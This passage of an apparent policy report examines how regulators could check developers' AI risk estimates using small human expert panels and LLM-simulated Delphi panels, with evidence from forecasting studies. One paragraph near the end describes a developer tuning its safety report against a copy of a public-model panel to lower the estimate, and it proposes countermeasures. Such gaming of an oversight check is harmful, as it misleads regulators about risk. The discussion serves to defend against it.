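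The replacement set has to be ready before models pass the highest level the old set covers. If a full panel takes four months and capability doubles in four months, the organiser should start the next panel when the best model reaches half that level. In the 16-hour example, that is eight hours, which a model would reach about five and a half months after the May measurement. Starting earlier would be safer, because faster progress than expected would leave the regulator without a valid estimate for a period.

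## What smaller and faster panels lose in accuracy

A panel that has to report before a release will probably have about ten members and one short discussion, whereas XPT had 169 people and four months. How much accuracy the smaller size costs depends mostly on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose individual errors have variance *s*², and the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. The average of *n* estimates then has:

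**Error variance = *s*² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]**

The sum of *n* errors contains *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) cross terms of *rs*², and dividing the total by *n*² gives the formula. A correlation of 0 means that one member's overestimate gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that everyone errs identically. The square root of the error variance is the standard error, the typical size of the panel's error. The table gives it as a fraction of a single member's:

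| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 169 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

If panel members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, cutting the panel from 169 people to ten raises the standard error by about 10%, whereas the same cut would roughly quadruple it if the errors were independent. Errors are unlikely to be independent on an AI panel, because the members read the same test results and follow the same researchers. Nobody can measure the correlation for catastrophes without outcomes, but an organiser could estimate it from calibration questions on related subjects.

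The formula covers only the scatter of the members' errors. If those errors average *b* instead of zero, the expected squared error grows by *b*², whatever the panel's size. LEAP's experts made a shared error of this kind about hard programming problems, and another thousand people from the same fields would probably have given a similar median.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites a 1978 result by Hogarth that the accuracy of an average depends on both the members' expertise and the independence of their errors, so weaker judges can beat stronger ones who think alike. If one specialist's forecast has a standard error of 1, the average of ten specialists whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.80. For ten people whose individual errors are 20% larger but have a correlation of only 0.2, the figure is 0.63. A regulator may therefore gain more by recruiting from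 different fields and employers than by adding members like those it already has.

### Small groups against large crowds

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 4,000 people at an event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then put people into groups of five to discuss half of the quantities and agree on an answer for each. WBGO (2018) reports that the crowd was more accurate when divided into these groups than as separate individuals, even though discussion makes people's errors less independent.

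On yes-or-no decisions, a large crowd can do worse than a small one. If each person has a 40% chance of being right and votes independently, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) describes research by Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues, who found that groups of about five to seven are likely to outperform larger ones on questions such as who will win an election. A risk panel gives probabilities instead of votes, so this is only indirect evidence for keeping such a panel small.

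An organiser who can rank people by past accuracy can instead average only the best of them. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested this in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and found that averaging five knowledgeable judges was very accurate in a wide range of settings. Soll says in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that the strategy is meant for pools of perhaps 30 to 100 people. Few regulators have such a pool with scored forecasts, though LEAP could become one as its questions resolve.

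### What training, teamwork and track records added

The largest experiments on improving forecasters took place in geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran randomised trials on their group's forecasters during the contest and reported them in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). Some forecasters received about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Some worked in teams and others alone. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters.

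The scores below are from the second year and use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this scale gives twice the usual score, so someone who answers 50% gets 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
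| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone cut the score by 8% and teamwork alone cut it by 18%. Trained teams scored 28% lower than untrained individuals, and superforecasters scored 51% lower. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* gives a smaller figure for teamwork, about 10%. These are average scores for individual members. A panel's combined estimate would improve less where averaging already cancels the errors that training or discussion removes.

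Training still improves accuracy and adds only 7.5 person-hours for a panel of ten. The superforecasters' lead is harder to reproduce. The researchers did not assign people to those teams at random, so the 51% reflects both the members' own skill and the benefit of working with other strong forecasters.

Forecasting skill appears to last. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the top performers did not fall back towards the average in either of two successive years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), a study of 743 forecasters and 199 events, describes individual skill as surprisingly consistent.

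*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a small crowd of superforecasters beats a larger ordinary one. In the fourth year, 139 superforecasters in ten teams and 430 other team members forecast the same 136 questions. The superforecasters' weighted average scored 0.156 and the others' scored 0.203, where lower scores are more accurate. Play-money prediction markets with 122 and 404 traders gave a similar result. Across both formats, the small crowds' scores were 21% lower.

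The researchers then recalculated the superforecasters' simple average with fewer teams. Going from all ten teams to two, or 24 to 28 people, worsened the score on these questions by only 6%, from 0.166 to 0.176. That was still much better than the 0.228 that over 300 ordinary forecasters achieved.

Identifying the most accurate forecasters took thousands of people, hundreds of questions and several years. At least among ordinary forecasters, one year's results only moderately predicted the next year's. *Crowd Prediction Systems* gives a correlation of 0.38 between their ranks in successive years of the polls, each with more than 100 questions. A regulator that weighted its panelists by their scores on ten calibration questions would be relying on a much noisier ranking.

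### How XPT's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had answers. (The Forecasting Research Institute presumably counts 172 because many of the 59 questions had several parts.) The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining several people's forecasts affected accuracy far more than the kind of forecaster did.

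Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
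| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these count as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' figures have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, and the superforecasters came closer. They expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured directly from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

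Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the combined forecasts did not beat the second rule. An analyst can extrapolate a trend in an afternoon, so a regulator should have that figure before paying a panel to forecast the pace of AI. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, and neither rule helps much with a risk that has no history to extrapolate.

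When the institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy, it found no significant relationship between accuracy and views on the risks by 2100. The experts' better record on AI therefore may not support their higher estimates of catastrophic risk. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals can still misjudge whether it will kill people.

The scored questions also covered only about three years, and four of the outcomes above concerned AI, all measuring its performance on tests. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Those answers will test forecasts over eight years, still far short of a century.

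### A two-hour panel

The first SaferAI study of AI-assisted cybercrime, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), used a fast expert panel, with a single two-hour online workshop and $200 offered to each participant. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems would succeed in creating malware with help from an AI model. They started from a baseline of 25% without AI. For each of five tasks from the Cybench test, they assumed that the model could solve that task and nothing harder.

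The experts had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read the material and answer alone, five to discuss their answers, and two and a half to revise them. The reef volunteers had 34 days for fourteen questions.

Murray and colleagues invited twenty people. Eleven accepted and nine attended, but two of those left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but later conversations confirmed that two participants had misread what was being asked, and the team discarded their answers. The published table therefore has estimates from seven people for the first two tasks and from five for the last three.

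The participants worked in two groups, with the same materials and procedure. Averaging each group's final answers gives:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
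| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

Lorenz and Fritz compared these panels with language models and calculated an average gap of 16.6 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought real malware development was too messy for the puzzles to be much of a guide.

Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but did not bring the two groups closer to each other. On the fourth task, Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it, while Group B's two members both settled on 33%. The gap between the groups' averages widened from 18 points to 25. If a regulator had hired only Group B, both members would have given it an answer of 38% for the hardest task, and it would not have known that similar experts in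 another session were answering 70% or more.

These numbers can't show how much of the gap came from haste, because no other panel answered the same questions with more time. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since only three people in Group A and two in Group B completed the harder tasks. Murray and colleagues still list the short deliberation as a limitation and expect that clearer questions and more time would improve the estimates. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their answer with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. An organiser could avoid this by shuffling the tasks.

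### How many people are enough

Recommended panel sizes differ partly because some refer to people discussing a question together and others to experts whose answers are combined. Murray and colleagues kept their discussion groups small because people in groups of more than five tend to leave some opinions unused. That fits Navajas' groups of five and the XPT participant who wanted teams of three to five. Current elicitation guidance recommends combining answers from four to ten experts, who need not all talk to one another.

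If members' errors have a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from 5 members to 10 cuts the standard error by 8%. Going from 10 to 20 cuts it by another 5%, as does going from 20 to 169. XPT and LEAP are larger because they also compare different kinds of forecasters.

According to a paper on Delphi studies that Murray and colleagues also quote, panels of fewer than ten are rare, but there is no agreed minimum. Their own experience is a better reason to invite more people than needed, since they sent twenty invitations and received only five complete and usable sets of answers. An organiser could reasonably aim for ten to twelve people who finish, in two groups that don't communicate until both have answered. The regulator can then see whether the two groups reach the same answer from the same evidence. Two groups take no more of the panelists' time than one, but they need a second facilitator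 or a second session.

### When the probability is small

Estimates of a catastrophe's probability can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so percentage points are a poor measure of the error. The averaging formula works better on the logarithms of the estimates. If a typical member is wrong by a factor of ten and the correlation between members' errors is 0.3, the combined estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 4.1 with ten people and 3.6 with 169.

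The way the organiser combines the answers can matter more than this. Suppose ten panelists re-estimate the developer's 0.5% risk from the opening example and answer 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 30%. Four common rules give:

| Rule | All ten members | Without the member who said 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Mean, pushed away from 50% | 1.4% | 0.24% |
| Average of log-odds | 0.61% | 0.38% |
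| Median | 0.4% | 0.3% |

By the mean, the developer has understated the risk almost eightfold. By the median, it has slightly overstated it.

One member's answer accounts for three-quarters of the mean. If that person misread the question or typed 30% instead of 3%, the regulator could reject a developer's estimate because of that mistake. The median is less sensitive to one mistaken answer, but it can also fail to reflect the concerns of a minority. If the four most worried members all raised their answers to 50%, the median would still be 0.4%.

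The second rule in the table comes from the IARPA tournaments, where researchers pushed average forecasts towards 0% or 100% to correct for excessive caution. The table uses the strength of correction that Atanasov and colleagues report for superforecaster teams. They tuned it on geopolitical questions, so there is no evidence that it suits rare catastrophes, where it cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds.

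Under the third rule, the organiser converts each probability *p* to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), averages the logarithms, and converts the average back to a probability. On the tournament's questions, this did about as well as averaging the probabilities directly, with scores of 0.157 and 0.156 respectively. In the ten-person example, the two methods' answers differ by a factor of six.

The best rule depends on the purpose. If the regulator thinks each member is equally likely to have the right probability, it should multiply the mean by the expected damage. If it is mainly worried about mistakes or a few extreme answers, the median is safer. Lorenz and Fritz use the mean by default and allow for alternatives such as the median. The regulator should choose the rule before it sees the answers, so that it can't pick the one that supports its position. It should also publish all ten numbers,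 so that readers can see that six members agree with the developer or put the risk lower.

It would take too long to learn from experience which figure was right. One year without a catastrophe favours an annual risk of 0.5% over one of 5% by a factor of only 1.05 (0.995 ÷ 0.95). Reaching a factor of ten would take about 50 such years, or one such year for each of 50 similar models. Lorenz and Fritz therefore test whether a panel is accurate on related questions with known answers, and whether it changes its estimates sensibly in response to new evidence. A panel could pass both tests and still be wrong about the risk of catastrophe.

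### What more discussion would add

A short discussion can correct misunderstandings. In Murray and colleagues' workshop, one expert answered 75% on the easiest task, far above everyone else, and changed it to 30% after the five-minute discussion.

In the first year of the IARPA tournaments, Mellers and colleagues compared team discussion with a much quicker method, showing people the spread of other forecasters' answers. Among trained forecasters in the first week of a question, those who worked alone scored 0.40, those who saw the spread 0.36, and those in teams 0.35, where lower scores are better. By the last week the scores were 0.29, 0.23 and 0.19. The teams' advantage over people who only saw the spread grew from 0.01 to 0.04, perhaps because team members shared news as events developed. A panel that answers once about an unreleased model is closer to the first week, so showing members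 a chart of the panel's answers and letting them revise privately might provide most of the benefit of discussion.

Longer discussion did little to narrow the largest disagreements, either in XPT or in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, which covered only AI. Karger and colleagues argue that XPT's result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they looked for support for what they already believed, especially on distant questions, where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because someone could also have good reasons to expect little harm soon and great harm later.

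A regulator with a few extra days would probably do better to spend them clarifying the questions. Murray and colleagues' participants had to ask how strong the company's defences were, how skilled the criminals were at using AI, and how much time they had. They also disagreed about whether the model could solve a task reliably or had solved it only once. The organisers could have settled these points in the briefing.

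## What AI forecasters can and cannot replace

Nine cybersecurity experts answered SaferAI's ransomware questionnaire over two rounds and a workshop. Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to an LLM panel and had final answers in under 11 minutes. The run cost $10.94 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $75.59 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whereas the human experts' time would cost about $108,000 at $300 an hour. Fees for the research project, including discarded runs, came to about $1,200. These sums exclude the researchers' own work, but an LLM panel is so cheap and fast that whether to use one depends almost entirely on how far a regulator can trust its answers.

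### Five roles and a mediator

The organiser first writes a briefing that contains the question, the assumptions and the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz run one language model five times, each time with a different role in the prompt. For the cybersecurity questions, the roles are a defensive security specialist, an engineer who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, an analyst who tracks criminal groups, and a compliance officer. In each prompt, Lorenz and Fritz explain how a Delphi study works and ask for a best estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The five runs produce their first-round answers separately.

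Another run of the model serves as mediator. It receives the five answers without names and summarizes their spread, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement, but doesn't recommend a number. Each simulated expert then gets the summary and confirms or revises its estimate, with a short justification.

After the last round, the organiser combines the answers, usually by taking the mean. The procedure needs no human after the briefing. The organiser can also repeat it with one thing changed, such as a piece of evidence or the wording of a question, which would be far too expensive with people.

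### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on numbers they could check. They used AI agents' success rates on BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 software flaws for which an agent must write a working demonstration. They hid one agent's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores and a description of each. These tests used one round and no mediator, so they show what the models can infer from a briefing but not whether the Delphi procedure helps.

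With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores.

The correlation of 0.95 to 0.97 on BountyBench overstates the panels' skill. Agents succeed at repairing flaws far more often than at finding them, so a panel can get a high correlation mainly by recognising which kind of task is easier. Within each kind of task, the correlation was 0.71.

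Lorenz and Fritz also withheld evidence, to check that the panels were using it:

| Test | Correlation with agents and test anonymous | Correlation with full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, within each kind of task | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The negative correlation is roughly what guessing produces here. If a panel always predicts the average of the visible scores, its prediction is lower when the hidden score is high and higher when the hidden score is low, because the hidden score is left out of the average. Revealing the agents' names produced most of the improvement, while descriptions of the tests alone made little difference.

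The models could have memorised published scores, but memory alone doesn't explain the result. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench scores without showing the models any other scores, the average errors were 13.4 and 18.9 points, roughly three to four times as large as with the full briefing.

The panelists were less good at stating their uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz hadn't asked for ranges at a fixed level of confidence, so this isn't strictly a calibration failure, but a regulator couldn't assume that such a range almost certainly contains the answer.

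### Why a catastrophe is harder to predict than a test score

A panel that estimates one agent's Cybench score is given the scores of 19 others, so much of the task is deciding which of them the agent resembles. A panel that forecasts a catastrophe has no similar models with known death tolls to compare against, and the outcome also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

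An average error of five points is small when scores run from 10% to 60%, but it is larger than the 4.5-point gap in the example of a developer who answers 0.5% and a panel that answers 5%. Cybench has 40 tasks, so its scores move in steps of 2.5 points, and forecasting them accurately can't show whether a panel can tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 0.05%.

On CyberGym, the panels did worst when the hidden agent was better than every agent they could see. A regulator would face this situation with each new leading model.

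Correct predictions of actual catastrophes would be much stronger evidence than any benchmark result, but nobody can collect enough of those.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on counts

Comparisons with human panels cover questions closer to those a regulator would ask. In the two-hour workshop on malware, the two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were 5.0 points from those of Group A, which expected more help from AI, while Claude Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points away and mostly higher. This agreement with Group A is hard to interpret because Group A may have been wrong.

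In SaferAI's ransomware study, the LLM panels' probabilities were close to the human medians, but their counts were not. For an AI system that can solve the hardest task, the final medians were:

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Nine human experts | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Attempts in total (product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

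All else being equal, a regulator using Opus 4.1 would report almost 19 times as many attacks as one using GPT-5.1. Lorenz and Fritz looked through the panels' written reasons but didn't find the cause of this difference. Both panels listed the same limits on the number of criminals, such as police action and a crowded market, but chose very different multipliers.

Distant dates caused similar problems. Lorenz and Fritz used two LLM panels to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 with strong warming, both LLM panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 from the specialists. For 2300, the two LLM panels' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study came out before the models' training ended, so its results may even have been in their training data.

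The wording of one question in the ransomware study led to a large gap between the human and LLM estimates. The worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average loss of $550,000 among victims who pay, and the task was to estimate the average ransom over all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each LLM panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which was a defensible reading of the question.

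The mediator's summary then made the disagreement harder to see. The one Opus panelist that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the estimate was far above the others. Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. This time, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. To rerun the question with human experts, the organiser would have had to reconvene the panel.

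### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI had already used simulated experts for the eight cybercrime models that its human panel didn't cover. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert roles and a fixed sequence of steps. Claude broke the benchmark task into parts and assessed their difficulty, gave an initial estimate, examined what its range would imply, and then gave a final answer. The team used one round because a second hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early trials.

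The procedure produced thousands of estimates. If all nine risk models had ten factors and five capability levels, five simulated experts would give 2,250 best guesses. One human cybersecurity expert checked the values for implausible ones. Spending one minute on each guess, which leaves little time to think about it, would take the expert almost a full working week.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model, where it could compare them with human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, two factors that are each 70% lower reduce the total by 91% (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). In some cases, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by more than ten times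 as much as the simulated experts did.

Murray and colleagues therefore warn that their LLM-based totals may be too low throughout. Such a bias would be awkward for a regulator mainly worried that the developer's own figure is too low. Lorenz and Fritz found the opposite with Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, whose counts were far above the human ones. The prompts differed as well as the models, so an organiser can't correct for the bias by assuming that LLM panels always err on one side.

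The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did. For some factors, they expected less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although they were told in the prompt that it could also solve all the easier ones. The difficulty ranking may have been wrong, or the model may have responded to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. Either way, a regulator that looked up the estimates could find a lower risk for a stronger AI than for a weaker one.

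### Level with the best human forecasters, on some questions

AI forecasters have improved quickly on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports October 2025 scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. At the rate of progress then, the best model's score would match the superforecasters' in November 2026.

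AI systems likely caught up with superforecasters sooner than projected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model turn them into a final answer. In September, Harford's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* gave scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public, on a newer scale where higher is better.

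The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those answers to questions they never saw. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with an outdated human baseline. The objection is sound, despite the company's commercial interest. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed to a bias in the humans' favour, since the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd.

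*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the problem that a system could do well on ForecastBench's market questions largely by repeating the current market price, which forecasters receive. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten that price, after correction for the number of tests. The problem matters more for risk panels, where a re-estimation has no market price to repeat and the only published figure may be the developer's.

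An AI beat human forecasters to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds competed, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches.

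Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each season, where zero is a draw:

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
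| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The results from 2024 and 2025 are too old to show that people are still far ahead of bots. The summer 2026 result doesn't prove that bots and people are equally good. Wilson's significance test implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction, so the bots could still be moderately worse or already better. Four professionals topped the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so an organiser can't get the same performance by averaging whatever systems are available.

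A good AI forecast costs little. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the more successful bot makers in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, mostly on repeated research and criticism by the model. At that price, the 50 estimates in SaferAI's questionnaire would cost $70. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one system that took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the US rate of colds will halve by 2040.

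### Questions that the contests leave out

That forecast about colds won't resolve for 14 years, and nobody has shown that an AI which forecasts well a few months ahead also does so decades ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written in November 2026 after conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, lists further gaps. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The staff thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters, and were preparing a new test. A regulator that wants conditional estimates for several levels of AI capability needs forecasters who can answer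 such questions well.

It also needs a causal estimate of how much releasing a model would change the risk, and a conditional forecast can mislead about this. If developers release only models whose safeguards have passed strict tests, forecasters may expect few disasters in the worlds where a release happens, even if each release makes a disaster somewhat more likely. An AI system could in principle separate the effect of a release from the circumstances around it by making estimates for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would have the patience to estimate. At least one company tries something like this, but no study has measured how well it works. The institute is using a strategy game for its experiments because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

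AI forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Its example is the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that within the year an AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. According to the institute's staff, telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't help, because it raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

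### People who forecast with AI help

A regulator could instead give its human panelists an AI assistant. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker AI assistant that gave no numerical forecasts. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, so a current model might help more. Because both groups had an assistant, the experiment doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also doesn't show that a person with an assistant beats the assistant alone, which is the more relevant question now that the best systems match professionals.

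Good Judgment argues for using superforecasters and AI together. Metaculus's professional forecasters may already work this way, since top forecasters commonly use language models for research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that an AI can do in half an hour what would take its author a week, but finds that the AI can't open some web pages, is sometimes too confident and misses connections that other forecasters would make.

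A shared assistant would also make panelists' errors more alike. If it cut each member's typical error by 24% but raised the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.6, the averaging formula gives a panel of ten the same standard error as before, about 0.61 times a member's original typical error (0.76 × 0.80). The organiser could avoid much of this by collecting first-round answers without AI and allowing the assistant only before the second round.

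### Copies of one model share its errors

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of a panel in which one model plays five roles. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five runs reduces the standard error to 96% of a single run's, and averaging a thousand reduces it to 95%. Nobody has measured that correlation for risks without known outcomes, but the ransom question shows how most of a panel can adopt the same interpretation.

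Giving AI forecasters different roles adds little variety to their estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialist roles with five identical superforecaster roles, the average estimates moved by only two to three points. On the ransomware questions, first-round answers differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After mediation, the gap between roles had shrunk to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4.

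A regulator that saw only the final round from one model could therefore mistake half a point of disagreement for near-certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread in the first round and the differences between base models. *AI forecasting in 2026* advises combining three to seven runs from different model families. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have worked on different problems. Human experts share blind spots too, as LEAP's forecasts of programming scores showed. This is a reason to run both kinds of panel and look for where they differ.

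### Whose model gives the answer

If OpenAI submits a new model for assessment and the regulator's panel runs on GPT, the regulator is using one OpenAI product to assess another. The studies by Lorenz and Fritz and by SaferAI don't show whether a model gives lower risk estimates for its maker's products, because their risk questions were about AI capability in general. Even without such a bias, the regulator would depend on the company it is checking, because the developer decides how to train the panel's model and when to update or withdraw it.

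Using a competitor's model would replace this conflict with another, because the competitor might gain from a high estimate. The regulator would also have to send the competitor confidential test results about an unreleased product. Harford is more broadly uneasy about accurate forecasts that depend on systems controlled by the world's largest companies.

Models that anyone can download avoid part of the problem, because the regulator could run one on its own computers and keep the same version for years. Two of these, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial models on the three benchmarks. But they came out after the benchmark results, so their training data may have included some of the scores. Some governments would also object to using them because both come from Chinese companies.

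Using any publicly available model creates another risk, because a developer that knows the regulator's model and prompts could repeatedly test drafts of its safety report on a copy of the panel and keep the wording that produces the lowest estimate. It can't do this with a human panel. To reduce this risk, the regulator could keep the prompts secret and select the models at random from a list fixed in advance. It should also publish each model's answer separately, because models can differ as widely as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did on the number of attacks.

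### Who writes the questions

These LLM panels depended heavily on human specialists. In SaferAI's study, specialists chose the scenarios, checked the baseline figures and reviewed the output. Lorenz and Fritz relied on worksheets from the human studies. Some companies now automate part of this work. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Mantic, which has worked for the British government, says that the most advanced models can write their own questions as well as answer them. A regulator would still need someone to decide whether those questions cover the risk the law addresses.

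Checking also requires people who know the subject. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that lost heavily on one question because it got the units wrong, and others that treated open questions as already settled. An expert would notice such an error in a single answer, but would probably miss some when checking 2,250.

An LLM panel can make the experts' work easier by testing the questionnaire first. For a few dollars, an organiser could run a draft through several models and look for questions on which the simulated experts split into groups. This would have exposed the ambiguity in the ransom question before nine people spent time on it. The organiser should hide the models' answers from the human panel until after its first round, or the experts may start from those answers instead of from the evidence.

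### Updates between human rounds

The quickest use of an LLM panel in a re-estimation is to update a human panel's figure when a new model comes out. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar with the ice-sheet study when they added observations from after 2018 to the briefing and reran GPT-5.1. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%. They claim only that the procedure can take in new evidence, not that a fall of this size was right.

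For small probabilities, a regulator could use the LLM panel for the change and the human panel for the level:

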